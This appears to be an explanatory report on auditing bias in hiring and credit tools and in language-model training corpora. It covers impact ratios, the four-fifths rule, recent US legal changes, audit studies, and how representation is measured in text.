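# Methods for auditing bias in training corpora and model outputs

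## How hiring and credit tools are tested for unequal outcomes

Bias auditing measures differences in how an automated system, or the data behind it, treats or portrays groups of people. It began with US employment law. Since the 1970s, American employers, regulators and courts have compared how often members of different groups pass hiring tests, and lenders have made a similar comparison for loans. Software now does much of the screening once done by written exams and loan officers, and auditors test it with the same comparisons. Researchers have since tried to apply the idea to the language models behind chatbots and to the corpora (large bodies of text) from which those models learn.

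An audit first finds skew, a measurable difference in how groups appear or fare. Whether the skew is unjust or illegal is a separate question. Hiring and credit are the natural place to begin because the measurement is simple and courts have spent half a century arguing over what it means.

### One decision and two groups

The test requires a decision point, where a person or system accepts, rejects or ranks identifiable individuals. Those individuals must be grouped by sex, race or another legally protected characteristic, and one outcome, such as an interview or a loan, must count as favourable. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive that outcome.

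Suppose a program screens applications for a job and passes some of them on to interview.

| Group | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Women | 150 | 54 | 36% |

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For women it is 0.36 / 0.50, or 0.72.

The usual standard for judging the impact ratio comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, a difference in selection rates large enough, and unlikely enough to be due to chance, to call for scrutiny. The program in the example would have met the standard if it had advanced six more women, for a total of 60. Their selection rate would then have been 40% and the ratio exactly 0.8.

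A ratio takes no account of how many people stand behind it. If one of two men advances and neither of two women does, the ratio is zero and tells an auditor next to nothing. Statisticians therefore add a two-sample z-test, which compares the observed gap with the gaps that luck alone would produce if both groups had the same underlying chance. The best estimate of that shared chance comes from pooling everyone: 154 of 350 applicants advanced, or 44%. With a shared rate p and groups of size n₁ and n₂, the gap between two observed rates has a standard error (its typical size from luck alone) of

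√( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ) = √( 0.44 × 0.56 × (1/200 + 1/150) ) ≈ 0.054.

The observed gap is 0.14, about 2.6 times the standard error, so z is about 2.6. If men and women had equal chances of being hired, a gap at least this wide in either direction would occur in slightly less than 1% of hiring rounds. By convention, a z beyond roughly 2 counts as statistically significant. The Supreme Court used the phrase "two or three standard deviations" in a 1977 case about juror selection, and lower courts have relied on it since.

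The ratio and the z-test often disagree. If the rates stay at 50% and 36% but the groups shrink to 20 men and 25 women, the ratio is still 0.72, but z falls to about 0.9, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 20,000 men and 20,000 women and rates of 50% and 48%, the ratio is 0.96, well above four-fifths, but z is about 4. Under the guidelines, a gap that passes the four-fifths rule may still amount to adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and one that fails may not if the numbers are small. For very small groups, auditors usually replace the z-test with an exact calculation of the probabilities.

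An audit's result also depends on which stage of the process it measures. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled on a Connecticut agency that used a written exam as the first stage of promotion to supervisor. About 54% of Black candidates passed, against nearly 80% of white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The agency later promoted a larger share of its Black candidates (23%) than of its white ones (13.5%), and it argued that this made up for the exam's unequal pass rates. The Court held that Black candidates who failed the exam could still bring a discrimination claim, however the others fared later. Auditors therefore need to measure a résumé screener's pass rates separately, even when the final list of hires looks balanced.

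### Tools that give scores

Many hiring tools give each applicant a score and let the employer set the cutoff, so auditors cannot count favourable outcomes from the tool's output alone.

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. For tools that score candidates, the city's rules have the auditor find the median score of the whole sample and calculate the share of each group that scored above it. Each group's impact ratio is its share divided by the highest group's share. Suppose a tool scores 60 men and 40 women, and 34 of the men and 16 of the women score above the median. The shares are 57% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.71.

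The median-score method treats the median as a cutoff, which the tool itself lacks. An auditor can apply it to any scored sample without knowing what the employer did next, but few employers hire half of all applicants. If the employer in this example interviews only the ten highest scorers, and nine of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 2.5% for women, and the ratio is 0.17. This ratio describes what happened to the applicants, although the median-score ratio is also correct.

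A credit model produces a score, and the lender's policy sets the cut-off for approval. Where the cut-off is known, auditors compute an approval-rate ratio the same way they compute the impact ratio in hiring. When most applicants are approved, this ratio can be close to 1 even if one group is denied far more often than another. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 92% of another has a ratio of 0.94, but it rejects applicants from the second group four times as often.

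The standardized mean difference is the common measure for scores, interest rates, credit limits and other numerical outcomes. It is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual values spread. If scores average 680 among white applicants and 650 among Black applicants, with a standard deviation of 80, the standardized mean difference is 30/80, or about 0.38. By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

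This measure needs no cut-off, so it is useful while a model is still under development, but it does not determine the approval ratio. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve, the lender approves about 77% of white and 65% of Black applicants with a cut-off of 620. That is a ratio of 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule. With the same model and scores, raising the cut-off to 720 lowers the rates to 31% and 19%, a ratio of 0.62, which fails the rule.

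### When nobody has recorded race

Testing for unequal outcomes requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Mortgage lenders have to collect applicants' race and sex. For most other consumer credit, federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask for this information, so an auditor of car loans or credit cards has to estimate it.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the standard method for estimating an applicant's race, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, later adopted it for its own analyses. The method starts with census tables that show what share of people with each common surname belong to each racial group. It multiplies each share by the fraction of that group's total population that lives in the applicant's neighbourhood, then rescales the results to sum to one.

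In a simplified example with only two groups, 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white. The applicant's neighbourhood holds four times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population. The weights are 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 2.4/2.8, or 86%. For an applicant with the same surname in a neighbourhood where that ratio is reversed, the estimate is 27%. When adding up each group's approvals, the auditor can count the first applicant as 0.86 of a Black applicant and 0.14 of a white one instead of assigning them to one group.

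The calculation assumes that, within a racial group, surname is unrelated to where a person lives. This is only roughly true, so the estimates are better suited to totals than to individuals. New York City does not accept such estimates in its hiring audits, which must use demographic data that people supplied themselves.

### What a low ratio proves

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, as when a recruiter discards applications from women. Investigators can look for it with matched-pair tests, which change only the signal of group membership and compare the results. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face harms one group more than others and the employer or lender cannot justify it, even if no one intended to discriminate.

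The second idea goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements still violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute against job discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) gives a compact history of what followed. This Justice Department opinion is hostile to the doctrine but explains clearly how it works.

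Congress wrote the steps for proving disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The plaintiff must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

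Selection rates are evidence for the first step, and even there they are not always enough. In a 1989 case, workers suing an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most of the unskilled staff were nonwhite and most of the skilled staff were white. The Supreme Court rejected the comparison because it did not identify a practice that had produced the imbalance. An automated screener is easier to challenge on this point than the makeup of a whole workforce, because it is a single practice with its own inputs and outputs.

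So the program with the ratio of 0.72 has not broken the law, but the employer must now explain the disparity. Suppose that the program favours applicants with unbroken work histories, and that fewer women have them. The employer would need evidence that gaps predict poor performance in this job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Charlotte Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, asks of any screening device, "does it actually measure what the job requires?" If the evidence exists, the next step is to look for alternatives. With software, the developer can remove or reweight the work-history variable, run the same applicants through again, and check how much the change reduces accuracy and how far it moves the ratio.

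Credit law long followed the same outline, with a legitimate business need in the place of job-relatedness.

### The federal government turns against the test

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement. The agencies spent much of the next twenty months doing so. The statutes have not changed, so private plaintiffs can still try to enforce disparate-impact liability in court, though the federal government has largely abandoned it.

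For credit, the change came through Regulation B, the CFPB's rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Federal Reserve wrote disparate impact into the regulation in 1977 as the "effects test", according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a final rule that replaced the test with a sentence that rules it out, effective 21 July. Neutral criteria now violate Regulation B only if a lender designs or applies them as stand-ins for a protected characteristic, intending to favour or disfavour people on that basis.

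The CFPB relied mostly on the text of the statute, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The agency reads those words as covering motives, not effects, and thinks the Federal Reserve was wrong to rely on legislative history. It also had a constitutional concern that fear of liability might push lenders to balance approvals by race, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

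The fullest reply is *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. It cites committee reports showing that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it wrote the credit statute, and notes that Congress left the effects test alone when it later amended the statute several times. It also cites a 2015 decision in which the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, partly because of similar history. The argument is respectable, but the 2015 decision involved statutory language about the consequences of actions, and the CFPB's whole case is that the credit statute has no such language. Courts will have to decide, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* they do not have to defer to the agency's reading.

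Two lawsuits now ask courts to set the rule aside. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C., but did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed a second case in federal district court in Boston. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs in the second case, announced it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

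The rule also narrows Regulation B's provision on discouraging people from applying for credit. The provision used to cover acts and practices, including where a lender places its branches and aims its marketing. It now covers only words and images directed at applicants or prospective applicants. People who never hear of a loan do not apply for it, so an approval ratio computed over applicants does not count them.

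In employment law, the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the rest of the executive branch, told the EEOC on 9 June 2026 that the Uniform Guidelines were unconstitutional. The office's main argument is that nearly every hiring requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer who faces liability for unequal results has reason to adjust them by race, and the Constitution forbids the government to push anyone to do that. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, whose fire department threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009.

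The opinion keeps disparate impact but treats it as a means of detecting hidden intent, and makes it much harder to prove. Employers would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Selection procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless they were irrational or arbitrary. Plaintiffs would have to prove, from the pleading stage onward, that the specific practice caused the gap.

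Burrows and other former EEOC officials responded on 1 July in a statement, summarized in the law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They noted that since 1964 Title VII has forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, which is language about effects. They objected that the opinion relies on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in the New Haven case and offers no evidence that the guidelines pressure employers into making race-based decisions. They also warned that the proposed standard would let employers adopt AI screening tools without checking them against the requirements of the job.

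The government has a point about the incentive problem, which arose in New Haven. The presumption of job-relatedness is harder to defend, because the 1991 statute requires the employer to demonstrate job-relatedness and a presumption in the employer's favour nearly removes that burden. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts.

NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* reported that the Office of Personnel Management removed the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures from the federal hiring rules, effective 31 July, but still requires selection methods to be job-related. The EEOC's agenda for the year listed its own withdrawal of the guidelines for November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review,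 and it was still there in October. The EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

Under Title VII, the EEOC can issue binding regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Its guidelines on what counts as discrimination therefore never had the force of the statute, and withdrawing them would not repeal it. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), employers would lose a safe harbour, an officially approved way of proving that a test with an adverse impact is job-related. Courts may continue to use the guidelines' methods as good practice. The four-fifths rule is in much the same position, since it was always a rule of thumb.

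The commission also voted 2–1 on 8 December to end the annual EEO-1 report, in which large employers had listed their workers by race, sex and job category since 1966. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, told NPR that companies had misused the figures to hire and promote by race and sex (*Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026), and she has argued that the agency can still subpoena data when it investigates. The dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, said that erasing data would only make discrimination harder to prove. The reports cover employees but not applicants, so nobody could compute selection rates from them, but investigators used them to decide where to look.

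### What states and cities still require

The disparate-impact test still has legal force at the state level, and some states have strengthened it. New York and Illinois have fair lending statutes that courts and state agencies read as covering disparate impact. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's Department of Financial Services reminded lenders by letter that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful in the state, as Greenberg Traurig noted. Maryland wrote discriminatory effect into its fair housing law in May 2026. At the federal level, the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the 2015 decision. A national lender therefore has little reason to stop computing approval ratios. The National Law Review similarly advises employers to keep analysing workforce data, preferably through lawyers so that the results stay privileged.

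New York City's Local Law 144 is the most specific of these requirements. It applies when an employer or employment agency uses an automated tool to replace or substantially assist human judgement in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results, including selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. A first violation carries a fine of up to $500, and later ones between $500 and $1,500 each.

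Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied, though a rejected applicant could cite the figure in a suit under Title VII or state law. The city may need to redraft part of the law because it defines the groups that an audit must compare by reference to the federal EEO-1 report.

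## What these tests miss in hiring itself

An employer can publish accurate impact ratios under Local Law 144 and still mislead a reader about how its tool treats applicants. The ratios depend heavily on choices the auditor makes before dividing one rate by another, such as which decisions to count together and which score counts as a pass. Hiring is easier to test than text because every applicant gets a yes or a no, but any version of the test built for text starts with the same weaknesses.

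### Adding different jobs together

Suppose an employer uses one screening tool for two jobs, and each job draws 100 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.0 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, and each gap is 2.8 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The pooled figures show perfect equality, even though group B applicants were at a disadvantage for the first job.

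Pooling can also create a gap where no job has one. Suppose one job selects 80% of each group and another selects 20% of each. If 80 of group A's 100 applicants apply for the easier job and 80 of group B's 100 apply for the harder one, the pooled rates are 68% and 32%, a ratio of 0.47. Statisticians usually deal with this by comparing the groups within each job and averaging the gaps. But averaging still hides the gaps for the jobs in the table, because they cancel, so the auditor has to look at each job separately.

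*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for other employers by having them play online games. The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role played from how random people in its database did. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those above 0.5. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

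The tool passes when its results are pooled. The selection rates were 58.3% for white applicants, 56.8% for Hispanic applicants, 53.3% for Asian applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants, so the lowest ratio to the white rate is 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had already published a similar pooled result.

Bommasani and colleagues then applied the four-fifths rule and the z-test to individual positions, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. Of the 772 positions they could test for adverse impact on Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) failed both tests. With that many tests, chance alone could flag a few dozen fair positions, so they used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which tightens the standard so that, on average, no more than about 5% of the flagged positions are false alarms. That left 82 positions (10.6%) for Black applicants and 47 of 883 (5.3%) for Asian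 applicants.

The flagged positions drew 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. (*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary for a general audience, published by Stanford HAI, gives 26% as a share of applicants, but in the paper it is a share of applications.) If Black and Asian applicants to the flagged positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most recommended group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have advanced.

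Sorting the positions into broad occupations was not enough to reveal this. Business and financial jobs had an overall ratio of 0.83 for Black applicants, which passes, yet 14% of the positions tested in that category showed adverse impact after the correction. Testing by sex alone flagged very few positions, 17 for women and one for men. Testing by race and sex together gave the worst figures, with nearly 44% of Black women's applications going to positions with adverse impact on Black women. Part of that increase may be arithmetic, since dividing applicants more finely creates more groups, and the highest rate among them tends to rise with the number of groups.

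The games contain no names, schools or addresses, and pymetrics says it tries to remove group differences from each model. But a model that passes on a developer's test sample can still fail on the people who apply.

Testing each job separately shrinks the sample. More than half of the 1,746 positions had too few applicants of known race to test for adverse impact on Black applicants. New York's rules let an auditor pool a vendor's records from several employers, which enlarges the sample but again lets gaps at different jobs cancel out. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to require ratios for each position. That seems right for positions with enough applicants, but passing a pooled test is weak evidence about any one of the others.

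### The same people, rejected again

An impact ratio is calculated separately for each employer, so it doesn't show whether different employers reject the same people. Suppose everyone applies to two employers, and each selects half of the men and half of the women. Both employers have a ratio of 1.0 whether they select the same people, leaving half the applicants rejected by both, or the second selects exactly those the first rejected, so that everyone is selected once.

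Among people who applied to four pymetrics-screened positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. The tool rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so four independent decisions at that rate would reject only about 3% of these applicants from all four. The study's baseline is more precise because it uses each position's rejection rate, and the observed share of applicants rejected everywhere exceeded that baseline at every number of applications.

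The abstract's more striking figure is that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were not recommended for any of them. Only 522 people applied exactly ten times, so this is about 20 people. The figure for four applications is more reliable because it is based on about 35,700 people. Most applicants (84%) applied only once, so their results can't show whether the pattern exists.

Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses a person's results for 330 days, so models that weigh the same traits in similar ways will keep rejecting the same person. In 42 cases, positions at different companies shared one model, so anyone rejected for one position would also be rejected for the other.

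It is harder to say how much of the repetition comes from sharing a vendor. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants whom every company rejected was about what independent decisions would produce. But the economists had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. A weak candidate may be rejected by four employers who have nothing in common, so some repetition would appear even without a shared vendor. The researchers had no measure of applicants' quality, and they acknowledge that this limits their finding on repeated rejection, though not the one on adverse impact.

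They also had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of 939 past applicants. Every applicant received at least 52 recommendations, but people do not apply to 495 jobs. When the researchers drew jobs only from those that shared applicants with the jobs a person had actually chosen, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

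All of this evidence concerns one vendor and one unusual kind of test, and the data end in 2022, so it is not enough to determine how current tools that read résumés behave.

### What New York employers published

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing report does not prove a violation.

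In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This figure overstates the problem, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough. Gerchick and colleagues also counted the breakdowns by sex, by race and by the two combined as separate results. Of these, 23% contained a ratio below 0.8, and none of those was a breakdown by sex alone. They also cite an earlier review of 13 reports in which 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8.

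A more serious problem is that some of the ratios came from test data. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, 16% used test data, and the researchers could not tell what the rest used. The law permits test data when an employer has too few real records for a meaningful test. For its test data, one audit drew applicants' scores from a random-number function. Scores drawn without regard to group will give ratios close to 1 in any large sample, whatever effect the tool has on real applicants. Another audit's test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

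Pooling was a problem here too, because an employer may legally post an audit that contains little or none of its own data, and readers often could not tell. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job being audited. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue contained some identical results, apparently from the same analyses. That may be legal, but a job seeker reading Pfizer's report would reasonably assume it was about Pfizer.

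An impact ratio should compare each group with the most selected group, so it should never exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained one that did. A single auditor produced most of these audits, and its way of combining data sometimes made a different group the basis for comparison.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the New York audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and several audits had more unlabelled applicants than labelled ones. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data did not give their race. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, reports that 24% of records lacked gender and 14.5% lacked origin.

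Auditors usually leave out applicants who don't state their demographic group, which is harmless only if those applicants fared much like the rest of their group. Suppose a tool selects 250 of 500 men and 184 of 400 women, for rates of 50% and 46% and a ratio of 0.92. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's rate would fall to 36.8% (184 of 500) and the ratio to 0.74, changing the result from a comfortable pass to a failure.

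Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for every audit that disclosed how many applicants lacked labels. For a group with *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and with *x* applicants unlabelled, the selection rate must lie between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

The researchers divided both ends of the range by the rate of the most selected group, leaving that rate unchanged. At the lower end, 70% of the ratios fell below 0.8. That end rests on the extreme assumption that all unlabelled applicants belong to one group and the tool rejects them all. When the researchers instead divided the unlabelled applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the labelled ones, the figure dropped to 28%. These figures show that many of the published passes don't rule out a ratio below 0.8, but neither is an estimate of how many tools fail the rule.

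Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many unlabelled applicants advanced. Gerchick and colleagues recommend this, but the law does not require it. Reporting this number may not narrow the range by much. If 48 of the 100 unlabelled applicants in the example advanced, the ratio could still be as low as 0.75, because those 48 might all be men and the other 52 all women.

Missing labels do not undermine every conclusion. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) hid race and sex labels in American census data and found that this changed which method of reducing bias the audit recommended in 37% of comparisons. But rerunning the audit with complete labels, on a fresh sample and with new random settings, changed the recommendation 54% of the time. A changed recommendation may therefore reflect ordinary instability rather than missing data.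 The study is less reassuring about impact ratios, because Tomar hid the labels only from the methods being compared and used the full set to measure how each group fared.

### A cut-off nobody uses

New York's median-score method can miss a gap because two groups can have the same median but very different scores above and below it. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, illustrate this with two groups whose scores follow bell curves with the same average but different spreads. For example, both groups might average 50, with a standard deviation of 5 in group A and 15 in group B.

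| Cut-off | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 98% | 75% | 0.77 for group B |
| 50 (the median) | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 60 | 2% | 25% | 0.09 for group A |

The audit reports a ratio of 1.0, but the tool would have an adverse impact on group B at an employer with many vacancies and a low cut-off, and on group A at a selective employer.

Filippi and colleagues, who worked at the auditing firm Holistic AI, also looked for the problem in real data. A recruitment company gave them scores from ten models for 77,460 candidates, along with the cut-off it actually used, 50 out of 100. They checked each model for sex and for ethnicity, which gave 20 cases. In four of them, switching from the median to the real cut-off moved at least one group's ratio across the four-fifths line. In three of those four, a group passed at the median but failed at the real cut-off.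 One of these drops was trivial, from 0.80 to 0.79. The other two were larger and both concerned candidates of two or more races, whose ratio fell from 0.85 to 0.75 under one model and from 0.88 to 0.78 under another.

The researchers propose calculating the ratio at every cut-off and reporting the average, along with the share of cut-offs at which the group passes. Under the model with the drop from 0.85 to 0.75, candidates of two or more races passed at 65% of cut-offs. This is a sensible check on a tool whose buyers will set their own cut-offs, though it also counts many cut-offs that no employer would choose. Filippi and colleagues agree that auditors should use the real cut-off where it is known.

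### Equal rates, unequal accuracy

Regulators like the impact ratio partly because an auditor can calculate it without knowing who would have been good at the job. But *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), an account of building software for Local Law 144 audits, points out that equal ratios do not show that a tool judges qualifications accurately.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group is qualified. A tool selects the 50 qualified men. It assesses women's applications so poorly that it effectively picks 50 women at random, about 25 of them qualified. The impact ratio is 1.0, but a qualified woman is half as likely to be selected as a qualified man. An auditor could catch this by comparing selection rates among qualified applicants only, but employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed. Neither the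 pymetrics data nor the employment agency's records included applicants' qualifications.

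## Carrying the test over from applicants to text

A hiring audit begins with a list of applicants and a recorded decision about each one. The corpora used to train language models instead hold hundreds of millions of web pages, books and forum posts. Few of these record anyone's sex or race, and nobody has accepted or rejected the people who wrote them or appear in them. To compute anything like an impact ratio, an auditor has to find a substitute for each part of the test.

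| Part of the test | In hiring | In a corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | An applicant | A document, a sentence or one mention of a person |
| Group | Sex or race, usually as the applicant stated it | The author's group, the subject's group, the dialect, or the place or site of origin |
| Favourable outcome | An interview, a job or a loan | Appearing at all, or appearing with words the auditor has chosen |
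| Baseline | The rate of the most selected group | Another group's rate, or an outside figure such as census shares |
| Statistic | Impact ratio | A ratio of two rates, or a group's share of the corpus divided by its baseline share |
| Threshold | Four-fifths, with a z of about 2 | None that anyone has agreed on |
| Justification | The requirement relates to the job | The text suits the purpose of the model |

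The choice of unit alone can reverse a result. Suppose a corpus holds nine biographies of women, each ten sentences long, and one 200-sentence biography of a man. Women are the subject of 90% of the documents but only 31% of the sentences. Sentence counts are closer to what a model learns from, since it trains on every word. Document counts suit questions about filters, which usually keep or drop whole documents.

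An audit of hiring can treat an interview as the favourable outcome because every applicant wants one, but an auditor of text has to decide which outcomes are favourable. Leadership words near a woman's name are probably good and crime words probably bad, but a higher count of women is harder to judge, since a page of celebrity gossip also raises it. A filter's decision to keep a document is the closest equivalent to a hiring decision, though it selects texts rather than people.

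### One corpus, two ratios

Suppose an auditor has 300,000 sentences about women and 700,000 about men, all from biographies, and a list of leadership words such as "led", "directed" and "founded". The words occur in 6,000 of the sentences about women (2%) and 21,000 of those about men (3%). Dividing 2% by 3%, as one would to calculate an impact ratio, gives 0.67.

This ratio measures association and does not account for how many sentences are about women. To measure representation, the auditor divides women's share of the corpus, here 30%, by their share of a baseline. Women are about half the population, so against that baseline the representation ratio is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6. If the biographies come from a historical record, such as a national biographical dictionary, and 30% of its entries are about women, the ratio against that record is 0.30 / 0.30, or 1.0.

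Correcting one kind of ratio need not change the other. If a developer duplicated every sentence about women in the corpus, their share would rise to 46% and the representation ratio against the population to 0.92, but the association ratio would still be 0.67.

### Half the population or the historical record

People who favour the population baseline argue from how the model will be used. Both women and men will use it, and someone who asks for a story about a scientist is not asking for a character drawn from an old biographical dictionary. They also point out that the record is 30% female partly because women were kept out of universities and public office, and because editors overlooked some who got in. Measuring a corpus against the record treats those exclusions and omissions as neutral.

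The historical record is useful as a baseline because it separates what the corpus builders did from what happened before them. A ratio of 1.0 means that they added no skew. Reaching equal shares would mean dropping 400,000 sentences about men, or finding or repeating as many about women, and a half-female collection about nineteenth-century generals would misrepresent history. But somebody compiled the historical record too. If the corpus and the dictionary both underrepresent the same women, the ratio is still 1.0.

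The record seems to be the better baseline for judging the people who assembled the corpus, and the population seems better for predicting what a model trained on it will learn. An auditor can report both, and should at least name the one used, because the same million sentences can underrepresent women by 40% against one baseline and represent them accurately against the other.

The association ratio also has a baseline, though it is easier to overlook. It assumes that leadership words should be equally common for both sexes. A gap could instead arise because fewer of the women in the record led anything. The auditor can check this by comparing women and men within each occupation, as with the pooled jobs in hiring. If the gap disappears among politicians and among painters, the mix of occupations explains it, but the skew would still be in the data used to train a model.

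Population shares are harder to apply to dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans use, in 12 public training corpora. All 12 contained less of it than US demographics would suggest. In RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's LLaMA models, it made up 0.007% of documents. But people who speak the dialect also write mainstream English, and much of the English-language web comes from outside the United States, so even a perfect sample of that web would contain less of the dialect than Black Americans' share of the US population. This hardly matters for RedPajama, since at 0.007% the ratio would be far below 1 with almost any baseline.

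### Examining data that nobody has labelled

Calculating any of these ratios requires counts, and web-scale corpora are too large to read or even open in ordinary software. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024), in *What's in My Big Data?*, built two tools for counting at this scale and ran them on ten corpora, processing more than 35 terabytes on a single large machine.

The first tool counts items in a corpus, such as the documents from each website, by splitting the corpus among many processors and adding up their tallies. Some tallies, such as one for every ten-word sequence, would not fit in memory, so the tool stores a short numerical code for each sequence. Two sequences occasionally share a code, which makes these counts slightly inaccurate. The second tool is a search index that finds every document containing a given word or phrase. Together, the tools can show how often "she" occurs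 or which sites supply most of the text, but not who wrote it.

*SoUnD Framework*, by Díaz, Dev and colleagues, offers a plan for deciding what to count. An auditor asks who is in the data, then what is in it, then how the two are associated. For the first question, the auditor might look at pronouns, dialects or names of religions, and for the second, topics, sexual content or the countries the pages come from. The paper advises starting with broad questions, such as whether the data depict people at all, because crossing every group with every topic would produce more results than anyone could use.

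Díaz and colleagues' most useful rule is to record whether each figure comes from the text itself or from another model's prediction. The word "she" can be counted directly, but a count of Black authors nearly always depends on a classifier, which may make more mistakes about some groups than others. They also warn that lists of identity terms have to be local, since the words people use for social groups differ between countries.

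### Four ways to attach a group to text

A Nigerian woman might write a page in standard British English about a male American senator, on a website hosted in Germany. Depending on the method, an audit could file her page under women, men, mainstream English, Nigeria or Germany.

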